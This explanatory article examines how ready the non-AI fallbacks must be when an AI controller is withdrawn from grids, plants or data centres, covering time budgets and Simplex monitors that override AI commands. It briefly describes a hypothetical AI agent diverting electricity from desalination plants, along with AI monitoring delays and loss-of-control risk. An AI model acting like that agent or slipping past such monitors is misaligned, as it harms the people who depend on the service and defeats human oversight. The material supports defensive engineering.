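# Hot, warm and cold standby for the controllers that replace a withdrawn AI system in critical infrastructure

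## What the standby tiers are and what it means to withdraw an AI controller

Hot, warm and cold standby are three levels of readiness for a backup system. A hot standby is running, synchronised with the system it backs up and able to take over at once. A warm standby is installed and partly prepared but needs more work before it can take over. A cold standby exists, but someone must start it, staff it or set it up from scratch. Computer disaster recovery planners use these terms for spare data centres, and engineers use them for spare controllers in factories, power stations and waterworks.

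AI systems now help run some of that equipment. When an operator takes such a system out of service, something without machine learning has to run the process in its place. This fallback may be older equipment, people working by hand, or a non-learned controller, whose behaviour comes from written rules or equations rather than from training data. The standby tiers seem a natural way to state how ready the fallback must be, but no standard or published study appears to use them for that purpose. Any such use is therefore an inference from control engineering, reliability theory, human-factors research and past incidents.

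### Three meanings of hot, warm and cold

The terms "hot" and "cold" standby are older than data centres. Railway depots kept a spare steam locomotive fired up because a cold engine took so long to start. By the 1950s engineers were writing about standby systems in the modern sense, where a "hot" system is already running and can take over immediately, while a "cold" one must be started first. The disaster recovery industry took shape in the 1970s, as organisations came to depend on their mainframes and wanted a second computer centre in case they lost the first.

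The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined such recovery sites in its 2010 contingency planning guide for federal computer systems, ranking them by how much equipment is already there. *Controller Redundancy Under the Hood* (Gupta, 2021), an article in the magazine of the International Society of Automation, also applies the terms hot, warm and cold to the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a fixed program and drives machinery. The article features the products of one manufacturer, Emerson, which is a reason for caution about its ranking of designs but hardly affects its definitions.

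| Tier | Recovery site (NIST) | Industrial controller (Gupta) |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | Full hardware and support staff; short setup; medium to high cost | Powered second controller in constant synchrony with the first; available at any time |
| Warm | Some or all of the hardware and software; medium setup; medium cost | Installed, powered or at least preloaded; may lack synchrony and may need a person to start the switch |
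| Cold | Space, power and environmental controls, no computers; long setup; low cost | Spare on the stockroom shelf; a technician must fetch, install and load it |

The tiers in the two columns are not equivalent. Gupta's hot standby can take over within a single cycle of the control program, while a hot recovery site may need hours. The mirrored site, a separate category in the NIST guide, is a closer match to Gupta's hot standby because it duplicates the primary site and copies its data in real time. An IT manager and a plant engineer who both promise "hot" standby may therefore mean very different things.

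Reliability theory, the mathematics of how systems fail, uses these terms in another sense. Nanda (2015), in *Reliability study of a coherent system with single general standby component*, defines a cold standby component as inactive, with a failure rate of zero while it waits. A warm component waits in milder conditions than full service. In the model of *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation* (2025), a standby unit switches on at a rate σ per unit of time, and σ is larger for warm units than for cold ones. The average time to switch on is 1/σ, so warm units start sooner, but they can also fail before they are needed. Real equipment often deteriorates while idle, so a failure rate of zero is not a safe assumption for a pump that has stood still for five years.

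Readiness costs money, and NIST matches the standby tier to the harm an outage would do. Its examples pair low-impact systems with tape backup and a cold site, moderate-impact ones with a cold or warm site, and high-impact ones with mirrored data and a hot site. Let t be the length of outage that a plan allows. As t increases, the cost of disruption, D(t), rises and the cost of the recovery arrangements, R(t), falls. NIST's chart places the best choice of t where the two curves cross. However, the total cost, D(t) + R(t), is lowest where D(t) rises as fast as R(t) falls, which need not be the crossing point, so the chart is better read as an illustration of the trade-off than as a method for choosing t.

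### Recovery objectives and the handover

Disaster recovery planners use three quantities defined by NIST. Maximum tolerable downtime is the total outage that the owner of a process will accept. The recovery time objective is the longest that one supporting system can stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable. It is normally shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because people still have to catch up on lost work after the system returns. The recovery point objective is the moment before the disruption to which the organisation can restore its data. With a nightly backup, up to a day's records may be lost.

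In a physical process, the counterpart of maximum tolerable downtime is the time budget, the longest the process can go without proper control before harm or an unacceptable loss of service. Recovery time corresponds to the switchover time, which runs from the decision to withdraw the AI until the fallback has stable control. These times can be much shorter than those for office work. NIST gives illustrative figures of 72 hours for processing invoices and 30 hours for preparing a report. Gupta notes that some industrial processes can stand a few seconds or longer with their outputs frozen at the last value, while many machines need a new controller within milliseconds.

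The recovery point has a less obvious counterpart. A controller carries a memory of what it has just been doing, such as timers, running totals and the last position it ordered for each valve. A backup that starts from an old copy may order a sudden jump. In the designs Gupta prefers, the primary sends all of this data to the backup on every program cycle, so the copy is never more than one cycle old. That works because the two controllers run the same program. A neural network's internal state means nothing to a conventional controller, which has to pick up the process from live measurements and from the current positions of the equipment. (This last point is an inference from how the two kinds of controller work.)

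Engineers often distinguish failover, an automatic change to the backup after a fault, from switchover, in which a person starts the change. Gupta treats the words as synonyms. In either case, something has to establish that the primary has gone. *Formal Verification of Consistency for Systems with Redundant Controllers* (2024) describes the common arrangement, in which the primary sends the backup a heartbeat, a message at fixed intervals, and the backup takes over when the messages stop. But the messages also stop if a cable breaks, and if the backup takes over while the primary is still running, two controllers send commands to the same equipment. To prevent this, the paper uses an outside reference point on the network as a tiebreaker.

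### Where AI sits in a control system

Operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, is arranged in layers. The bottom layer consists of field devices, which include sensors that measure a tank's level or a line's voltage, and the valves, pumps and breakers that change it. Above them, local controllers such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the measurements and adjust the equipment many times a minute or even a second. In the next layer, operators supervise the whole site by watching screens, responding to alarms and changing the local controllers' targets. There may be planning and optimisation software above that. Many plants also have a separate safety system, which shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, regardless of what the other layers are doing.

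In a water utility, for example, a local controller starts a pump when the reservoir falls below its target level, and an operator in the control room sets that target. An optimiser may recommend a higher target overnight, when electricity is cheap. An AI system can take over any of these three tasks, and the amount of conventional control that remains beneath it depends on which one it takes over.

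AI has spread far enough in operational technology (OT) that US, Australian and allied cyber agencies issued joint guidance on it in December 2025. Some of this AI only advises staff. For example, the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's power grid, announced in 2025 that it would pilot generative AI software to analyse outage reports for its staff. If the operator withdrew that software, engineers would go back to reading the reports themselves, and every controller on the grid would keep working as before.

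Google's data-centre cooling is an older example of AI that sets targets. In 2018 the company described a cloud-based system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose new cooling settings. The local control system checked those settings before acting on them, and staff could return the site to its ordinary rules at any time. Withdrawing the AI from such a system removes only the source of new targets, because the non-learned controllers run throughout. The last target stays in force until somebody changes it. This may be harmless for an hour but wasteful or unsafe after the weather changes.

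Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has given AI more direct control of equipment. In a 2022 trial with the chemicals company JSR, its software, which learns by trial and reward, operated valves on a distillation column for 35 days. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several AI agents of the same family were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Both accounts come from Yokogawa itself. The JSR case matters for standby because conventional automation had not coped with that part of the column, and experienced staff had worked the valves by hand. If the AI were withdrawn, the plant's other control loops and its safety system would keep working, but the only proven fallback for those valves was manual operation.

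One plant can therefore have fallbacks at different levels of readiness for the same AI. Local control loops that are already running are a hot standby. The staff who would choose the loops' targets may be a warm standby, or a cold one if the people who once did the job have retired.

### Withdrawal is not failure

Withdrawal means removing an AI system from control of a process, by choice or by outside order, whether or not it has failed. Conventional redundancy addresses a different problem, the breakdown of one of several similar machines. *Redundancy of Service* (2019), from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on industrial systems, makes the usual recommendations: hot standbys in diverse locations against loss of control, and cold-standby or replacement hardware "of similar models" in case an attacker changes the passwords. A second copy of a withdrawn AI does not help, because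 whatever made the first unacceptable, whether a flaw in its training or a court order, applies equally to the second.

Detection also changes, because an AI system may be working normally and still sending its heartbeat when an operator withdraws it. A backup that takes over only when the heartbeat stops would then never take over. Someone has to order the change and remove the AI's ability to send commands, or the process will have two competing controllers, which heartbeat schemes are meant to prevent. Both requirements are inferences from how those schemes work.

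How much warning the operator gets depends on the cause. Bad behaviour may appear gradually, as a drift in test results that leaves weeks for planning, or suddenly, as when the AI opens the wrong valve. In the sudden case, the fallback also takes over a process that is already in trouble. If an attacker compromises the AI, the operator gets warning only if defenders find the intruder before the intruder acts, and any fallback that shares the AI's network may be compromised too. A supplier outage can cut off a cloud-hosted system between one instruction and the next. This is strictly a failure, and it becomes a withdrawal when the operator decides not to wait for the service to return. A supplier that retires a product can give months of notice. A legal order may allow a long compliance period or almost none.

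Advance warning is useful because operators can move a fallback from one standby tier to a readier one. Nanda's model includes a component that begins cold, moves to a warm state after a set time and enters full service only when the system needs it. An operator with a day's notice can similarly prepare a cold fallback by calling in a crew, running up an idle pump and testing it before the AI is withdrawn. Without notice, the fallback has to start from whatever state it is already in.

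The clearest recent case of an AI system being withdrawn while it still worked as before began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent an export-control directive to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive required a licence before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on its own staff. Officials were reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could find the same software flaws.

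At least some people had warning, but it was short. According to an official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials pressed the company for hours that morning to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios of a 1 p.m. call that allowed 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the directive arrived, and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. A customer who learned of the directive the moment it reached Anthropic would have had less than five hours to prepare.

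The withdrawal also went further than the government's directive, which restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including US businesses with no foreign staff. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off. Some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 a little earlier, after government approval on 26 June.

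Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were general-purpose models, not plant controllers. Fable 5 was a commercial product, and Mythos 5 went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Their withdrawal is evidence of how suddenly a supplier can withdraw a working model, and for how long, but not of how a power station or waterworks would cope. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer could switch to one of them the same evening. A plant owner could not safely put an untested model in charge of a chemical process that quickly, and would need a fallback that an order to an AI supplier could not disable.

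### Four measures of readiness

A fallback for those 19 days would have needed more than a quick start, because readiness has at least four parts. Switchover time is how long the fallback takes to gain stable control. Start probability is the chance that it works when the operator calls on it. Degraded capacity is the share of normal service it can deliver, and endurance is how long it can keep going before it runs out of people, parts or supplies.

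Existing practice already treats some of these separately. US federal rules cited by NIST set one requirement for speed and another for endurance: essential government functions must resume at an alternate site within 12 hours and continue there for up to 30 days. NIST also recommends batteries for short-term power and fuel-burning generators for long-term power. Batteries take over at once but soon run down, while generators start more slowly but run for as long as the fuel lasts. Backups also differ in capacity. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, describes a warm site as generally able to sustain critical work but unable to activate every system. A faster backup is also not necessarily more reliable. In reliability theory, warm units start sooner than cold ones but can fail while they wait.

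Hot, warm and cold describe how quickly a standby can take over, and their meanings differ between a data centre and a control cabinet. An operator might have a conventional controller that takes over in a tenth of a second and holds a plant at 60% of its output, alongside a retired crew that needs two days to assemble but could then run the whole site for months. The controller is a hot standby and the crew is a cold one, but the operator can't tell from these labels which of them would keep the service going for 19 days.

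## How long a system can run before the fallback must take over

Whether a fallback is fast enough depends on the process it takes over. A crew that needs two hours to start the pumps is fast enough if the reservoir is full, but a two-hour delay is far too long for a power grid that has just lost a generator. The time available depends on what the process has stored, such as water in a tank, the capacity of a coolant to absorb heat or the momentum of a spinning turbine, and on how fast that store runs down without proper control.

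A rough estimate takes one division. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start with the gap between the alarm setting of a measurement and the value at which harm occurs. They divide it by the rate at which the measurement changes:

time available = (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

The two engineers modelled a chemical plant where a gas compressor had an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C. If the temperature rose by a steady 4 °C a minute (an invented rate), it would reach the limit ten minutes after the alarm. Real processes seldom change this steadily, so the engineers check each estimate against a computer simulation of the plant.

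### The time-budget condition

When an AI controller misbehaves or fails, the fallback is fast enough only if

detection time + decision time + handover time + settling time < time budget

Detection lasts from the loss of proper control until a person or instrument identifies it. A person or software must then decide to withdraw the AI. Handover cuts off the AI's commands and gives the fallback control of the equipment, and settling lasts until the fallback holds the process steady. Handover and settling together make up the switchover time. The fallback can bring the process back to safety only from a certain set of states, called the recoverable region. The process must still be in that region when the fallback takes control, and it can leave the region well before any damage occurs.

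A planned withdrawal is easier to handle. If the AI is still working properly, it can keep running the process while people decide what to do, and the time budget starts to run only when it gives up control. Detection and decision therefore use none of the budget. This is an inference from the condition, but it explains why the same fallback may be fast enough for a supplier's retirement notice and too slow for a sudden fault.

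Safety engineers do a similar calculation for automatic shutdown systems. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, adds up the response times of the sensor, the logic and the final element, usually a valve, and requires the total to be less than the time available. He uses the response times expected at the end of the equipment's service life, because valves stick and sensors foul, which slows the response. A common rule of thumb limits the response time to half the time available. Dearden calls that figure somewhat arbitrary and calculates that, over ten years, it allows for a response that slows by about 7% a year. He suggests allowing 0.5% a year for electrical parts and 2% for valves and sensors on clean duty. By the same reasoning, a fallback will probably take longer to switch over as it ages than it did when engineers measured it at installation.

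Operators need much longer to respond than valves do. Akintoye and Harrow break the operator's task into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and the industry guidance they follow recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm. They simulated a loss of refrigerant, a blocked outlet and a loss of feed on a distillation column. In all three cases, the time available was well below that minimum, so they concluded that an alarm and an operator could not count as effective protection.

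The decision to switch can also take so long that the speed of the backup hardly matters. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading at CME, the derivatives exchange, for about ten hours. According to Carrier Management (2025), staff had not followed procedure when they switched the cooling towers to a winter setting a day earlier, and the first repairs made matters worse. CME had a backup site in the New York area but chose not to start the complex move there. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* reported that the information CME had pointed to a brief outage. Staying put would have been reasonable if the outage had lasted an hour, but it was expensive given how long trading stopped.

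### Process safety time and tolerable loss of service

Engineers in the process industries use the term "process safety time" for the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from the international standard IEC 61508-2. *Configuring the safety program*, from a manual for Siemens safety controllers, defines it more plainly as the time for which the process can be "left to its own devices" without creating danger.

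Practitioners disagree about when to start counting. The standard counts from the failure, but Dearden counts from when the safety system trips, because nobody may know when the trouble began. Because of this confusion, the committee behind a related standard was drafting a separate term, maximum equipment response time, according to a member who spoke on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025). For an AI withdrawal, a time budget includes detection time if it starts at the failure but not if it starts at the alarm. An operator who counts from the failure and forgets to subtract detection time will overestimate how long the fallback has to take over.

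Process safety time is often much shorter than the time customers can do without the service. UK financial regulators' impact tolerances, which cap the disruption to an important service, concern that longer period. The time budget for a given process is whichever limit comes first.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how much faster a grid can collapse than be restored. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission grid operators, dates the first major loss of generation to 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds and the restoration at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A fallback that needed half an hour to take over would have been quick compared with the restoration,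 but too late to act during the collapse.

Spain's grid had shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage, which could have helped when voltage rose too high. Operators switched them by hand and had connected about 58% of their capacity by 12:32. Power Magazine notes that operators had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes earlier, when voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect them. The idle reactors were a warm standby, but the voltage rise required a hot one. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid, operated in time but could not stop the collapse because the problem was excess voltage, so even a hot standby has to suit the fault.

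### From two seconds to a day

A fallback that controls grid frequency has some of the least time to take over. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes a grid where 30 identical generators together supply 30,000 megawatts. When one fails, customers still draw the full 30,000 megawatts, and the missing 1,000 comes from the rotational energy of the other 29 machines, which slow down. The 29 machines store about 4 gigawatt-seconds each, or about 116 in all, and the shortfall uses up 1 gigawatt-second every second. Frequency falls from 60 hertz to about 59.7 after one second and reaches 59.5 after about two, when relays in most of the United States start to disconnect customers.

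Those two seconds depend on the size of the loss. The same grid has about one second after losing 2,000 megawatts and more than six after losing 500. If frequency changes too fast, the grid may not recover, and ENTSO-E's criteria for frequency stability describe a rate beyond which countermeasures cannot act in time. Voltage has a separate time limit. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the expert panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid in step with its neighbours.

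The time available also depends on the AI's task. An AI that corrects frequency directly needs an automatic hot fallback. If the AI only sets each generator's output for the next hour, the generators' own governors keep responding to frequency after the AI is withdrawn. The fallback then has far longer to take over, and North American rules allow a backup grid control centre up to two hours to do so.

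Data-centre engineers call their time budget the ride-through time, which Davis and Bizo (2023) define in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* as the calculated worst-case time between a loss of cooling and an interruption to computing. Backup batteries usually power the computers but not the chillers and pumps, so the servers keep producing heat while the cooling restarts. According to ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a 2025 request for research from the society of heating and cooling engineers, air-cooled data centres typically have a ride-through time of at least one minute, and often several. Liquid-cooled servers at full load slow themselves down about 30 seconds after the flow stops. That measurement comes from servers of up to 160 watts, and today's run much hotter, so they may slow down sooner. A large tank of coolant around the equipment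 can lengthen the ride-through time.

The 30 seconds start when the coolant stops, which isn't necessarily when the AI is withdrawn. Withdrawing Google's cooling AI, for example, would have left the local controllers running the pumps.

In a chemical reactor that produces its own heat, dividing the remaining temperature margin by the current heating rate can dangerously overestimate the time left. Suppose that cooling fails when the contents are 50 °C below their limit and warming by 1 °C a minute. Division gives 50 minutes. But reactions speed up as they get hotter, and if the heating rate doubles with every 10 °C, the contents reach the limit in (10 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁵), or about 14 minutes. The first 10 °C take about half of that time. These numbers are invented, and real reactors vary widely, but this acceleration is why a reactor needs a fallback that acts early.

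Planning work is at the other extreme. If an operator withdraws the AI that writes tomorrow's pumping or generation schedule, the withdrawal has no physical effect until tomorrow. Staff have until the schedule is due to write it themselves, and they can adapt today's if they run short of time.

| Task of the AI | What runs out | Time budget | Slowest standby that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grid frequency | Energy of spinning generators | About 2 seconds (Denholm and colleagues) | Hot, fully automatic |
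| Circulating coolant to liquid-cooled servers | Heat capacity of chips and coolant | About 30 seconds (ASHRAE) | Hot |
| Cooling an air-cooled data centre | Heat capacity of air and equipment | One to several minutes (ASHRAE) | Hot, or warm with an automatic start |
| Controlling a distillation column | Margin to equipment limits | Well under 20 minutes (Akintoye and Harrow) | Hot |
| Cooling a reactor | Margin before the reaction runs away | 14 minutes (invented example) | Hot |
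| Filling a reservoir | Stored water | 1 to 4 hours (invented example below) | Warm, or cold if a crew can arrive in time |
| Writing tomorrow's schedule | Hours until the schedule is due | Up to a day (inferred) | Cold |

The last column is an inference from the budgets and assumes that the AI acts on the equipment directly, with no working controller beneath it.

### When the AI changes the budget

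Imagine a reservoir that must always keep 2,400 cubic metres for firefighting. When pumping stops, the town draws it down by 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If the reservoir holds 7,200 cubic metres at that point, the time budget is (7,200 − 2,400) ÷ 1,200, or 4 hours. If an AI has let the volume fall to 3,600 cubic metres to save energy, the budget is (3,600 − 2,400) ÷ 1,200, or 1 hour.

A crew that needs three hours from the first alarm to reach steady pumping is an adequate cold standby for the fuller reservoir, but would be two hours too late for the emptier one. The AI's operating policy has therefore changed the standby tier the utility needs, even though the pumps and crew are the same. It may have done so without breaking any rule, because 3,600 cubic metres is still above the firefighting reserve.

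The utility can prevent this by basing the minimum level on how long the fallback takes to take over. If a crew needs three hours, the level must stay above 2,400 + (3 × 1,200), or 6,000 cubic metres. The calculation has to use the heaviest likely demand, because if the town draws 1,800 cubic metres an hour on a hot evening, the level falls from 6,000 to 2,400 in only two hours. A higher minimum reduces the energy savings from the AI. The utility could instead keep the lower level and pay for a warm standby, such as an operator on site at all hours. Either choice is defensible, but a utility that counts the savings and not the cost of the faster fallback overestimates the AI's value.

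An AI's operating choices can shorten the time before the fallback must take over. Denholm and colleagues point out that a generator contributes inertia only while it is connected and spinning. If an AI schedules fewer large generators because wind power is cheaper that day, it may leave less time after a fault, unless batteries or other fast equipment make up the difference. An AI that lets a data centre run warmer to save electricity presumably shortens the ride-through time, though ASHRAE lists the effect of coolant temperature among the questions that still need research.

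### Stopping in sequence

Switching everything off is the obvious fallback for some machines, but not for a running chemical plant, which holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that an abrupt halt can release them and cause a runaway reaction or a toxic leak. Operators therefore need a sequenced shutdown, in which they or an automatic system bring the plant down in a set order. A typical sequence might be to stop the feed first, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies away, and only then release the pressure.

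Shutting down a plant is itself a control task, and US law treats it as one. Safety rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and a federal court that halts a dangerous workplace must allow for a "safe and orderly" stop. Machinery standards also distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop that removes power at the end. A plant therefore cannot remove its AI and then look for someone to carry out the shutdown. Whatever performs the shutdown must be ready within the time budget.

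A safe shutdown is better than continued operation when the plant can reach a stable resting state in time and its customers can manage without its output. The distillation column meets both conditions, because an automatic system can shut it down when an operator would respond too slowly to save it, and it makes an industrial chemical that customers can wait for. Once the plant is at rest, the short process safety time no longer applies, and the owner has as long as customers will wait to restore production. A hot automatic shutdown with a cold fallback for production may therefore be safer and cheaper than trying to keep a complex plant running by hand.

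Partial shutdown is another option. When a power fault stopped every chiller and water pump at a US physics laboratory's data centre, staff began switching off computers to reduce the heat (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2025). Power grid operators use load shedding in the same way, cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

When people depend on a service from hour to hour, a full shutdown may protect the plant but harms its customers. Perez describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restore the supply right away, because capacity takes days to return. In September 2026, a cyanobacteria bloom actually shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. Shutdown is therefore a last resort for a water utility unless its stored water can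 last through the whole restart.

### When the AI gets worse slowly

All of these budgets assume that somebody notices the fault. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes "silent degradation", in which an AI model keeps responding on time and in the right format while its answers become increasingly inaccurate. Shelby's example is a credit-scoring model that is applied to a new kind of customer. Monitoring that checks only for outages shows a healthy service throughout. Shelby writes about banks, but a heartbeat between industrial controllers would miss the same fault, since it confirms only that the primary is running.

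In the example of the reservoir holding 7,200 cubic metres, the AI's demand forecast could drift so that it pumps 300 cubic metres an hour less than the town uses. After eight hours the reservoir would hold 4,800 cubic metres, and the time budget would have fallen from four hours to two, even though no pump had failed and every command had been valid. If the only alarm were set at 3,600 cubic metres, it would sound after twelve hours, with one hour remaining when the crew needs three. An alarm at 6,000 would sound after four hours and leave just enough time. The alarm level must therefore be based on how long the fallback needs as well as on the danger level.

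Storage makes this harder, because a large buffer lengthens the time budget and also hides the fault. Liquid-cooled servers offer a small example.

In the tests reported in *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025), the temperature inside the enclosure barely changed when coolant began to leak, because the equipment and surrounding air absorbed the heat. Coolant pressure and humidity clearly distinguished leaks from normal operation. A water utility could likewise compare the flow from its pumps with the town's demand, which would reveal the 300-cubic-metre shortfall hours before the water level looked unusual.

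Slow monitoring can also use up the time budget. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI coding agents inside a generic AI company and found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid controls ineffective. One concern was a 30-minute monitoring delay, given how fast agents act. The same delay would use an eighth of the full reservoir's budget and is sixty times the budget of a liquid-cooled server.

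Operators may also fail to recognize the real problem when an alarm sounds. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded during a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, that killed four workers. Perez cites the official investigation, which found that staff blamed the pressure on a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes. Operators who have watched an AI recover from many small upsets could make a similar mistake, and the time they spend on the wrong explanation would leave less time for the handover.

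## Automatic fallback controllers that run alongside the AI

An automatic fallback can take over without waiting for a person to diagnose the problem. Software compares the process with limits that engineers set in advance and can switch controllers within milliseconds. Control engineers have worked on one such design, the Simplex architecture, for more than two decades, and many now use it to guard controllers built on machine learning. They call the wider field of checking a system while it runs, and overriding it before it does harm, runtime assurance.

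### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The name Simplex had already appeared in the title of a 1998 conference paper, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) cites. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is unproven. A user runs the fast program, checks whether its output is in order, and falls back on the slow one if the check fails or the fast program overruns its time limit. The final list is therefore always correct and usually arrives quickly.

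A physical process is harder to check than a sorted list, because engineers often can't tell whether a single command is right. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. If the simple controller could still stabilise the process afterwards, the command is safe to carry out, even if it isn't the best one. Each control cycle then has four steps:

1. The high-performance controller, in this case the AI, proposes a command.
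2. A monitor takes the latest measurements and predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. A switching rule compares that state with the recoverable region of a simple controller, which engineers have verified in advance.
4. If the state lies inside the region, the AI's command goes to the equipment. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and keeps control until the process is well inside the region again.

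Sha adds three conditions. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, which must always run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the 777 should stay within the flight conditions that the older control laws can stabilise, so the secondary controller limits the normal one even on flights that don't need the fallback.

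*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a Simplex fallback only has to maintain or restore safety. It does not have to do everything the AI does, so a controller that brings a plant to a safe stop and leaves it there would qualify. Of the four measures of readiness, Simplex addresses switchover time and supports a high start probability, but it does not guarantee any level of degraded capacity or endurance.

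Using Simplex for withdrawal would require two changes, both inferred from how it works. First, operators would need their own switch, because the monitor, like a heartbeat scheme, would not detect a withdrawal ordered for outside reasons. Second, the fourth step would need a lock to keep a withdrawn AI from regaining control. An ordinary Simplex system returns control to the AI once the process has settled, perhaps seconds after the AI was removed.

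### The recoverable region

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give a formal definition of the recoverable region. Let C be the set of safe states, and let S₀ be a smaller set inside it where the fallback can hold the process indefinitely. For a recovery time T, the region is

R(T) = {x₀ in C : under the fallback, x(t) stays in C from 0 to T, and x(T) is in S₀}

A state belongs to the recoverable region if the fallback, starting there, reaches S₀ after time T without leaving the safe set. This region can be much smaller than the safe set. For example, a car that can no longer brake before hitting a wall is outside the region, although it is still undamaged and therefore in the safe set.

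A simple process shows how delay reduces the region. Let x be the deviation from a target, and suppose that it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x + u

where u is the control, which can take any value from −1 to 1. The deviation feeds its own growth, as heat does in a runaway reaction. If x is just below 1, full opposite control (u = −1) outweighs the growth and x falls. At exactly 1 the two cancel, and above 1 the growth wins. By symmetry, a fallback that is ready at once can recover any x between −1 and 1.

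Now suppose that the AI fails with u stuck at 1, and that the fallback takes over after a delay d. During the delay, the solution of the equation is

x(t) = (x₀ + 1)eᵗ − 1

The fallback can succeed only if x(d) is below 1, so the starting value must satisfy

x₀ < 2e⁻ᵈ − 1

The limit is 0.81 for a delay of 0.1, 0.21 for a delay of 0.5, and zero for a delay of about 0.69. If the control can stick at either extreme, the AI must also keep x above the matching negative limit, so the permitted band narrows from both sides as the delay grows and disappears at about 0.69.

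One unit of time in this model is the time an uncontrolled deviation takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. If that is ten minutes, a fallback with a one-minute delay leaves the AI 81% of the recoverable range. A five-minute delay leaves 21%, and a seven-minute delay leaves no safe operating point. A slower fallback therefore restricts how the AI may run the process even in normal operation, much as a slower crew forces a water utility to keep its reservoir fuller.

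Rearranging the same formula gives a time limit that depends on the state of the process. With u stuck at 1, the fallback must take over within ln(2 ÷ (1 + x)), which is 0.69 at x = 0 but only 0.29 at x = 0.5. Kim and colleagues review a method called gatekeeper that does this kind of calculation while the system runs. It simulates running the main controller for some time and then switching to the fallback, and looks for the latest switch that would still be safe. An older method, model predictive shielding, tests only a switch at the next update. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the main controller running wherever shielding does, and it may do so in more cases. However, both methods can intervene when the main controller would have stayed safe by itself, because they check only whether the fallback could rescue the process.

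Eventual recovery may also be too slow. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing backup designs do not set a deadline for recovery, and propose a method that does. In the worked example, full opposite control needs 4.6 units of time to bring the deviation from x = 0.99 back to zero. If the fallback has only one unit of time to do this, x can be no higher than 0.63 when it takes over. With a delay of 0.1, this deadline lowers the AI's operating limit from 0.81 to 0.48.

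Designers can also set the switching threshold so that the fallback has some power in reserve. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets it below the point where the fallback's command reaches its maximum. In the worked example, a fallback that applies u = −2x reaches that maximum at x = 0.5. It can still recover the process from x = 0.9, but it would have no extra power to use if something else went wrong during the recovery.

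### Tests on a pendulum, a rover and a delivery robot

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a complete system around a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm must keep upright. A small neural network balanced the rod, with a conventional controller as the fallback. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combined the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into a single number, which stays below 1 inside the estimated recoverable region. It also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time, which mattered because the slowest took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control cycle. When the network began to lose control of the rod after a strong push, the monitor switched to the conventional controller, which steadied it. Control returned to the network only after the number had fallen below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching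 between the two controllers.

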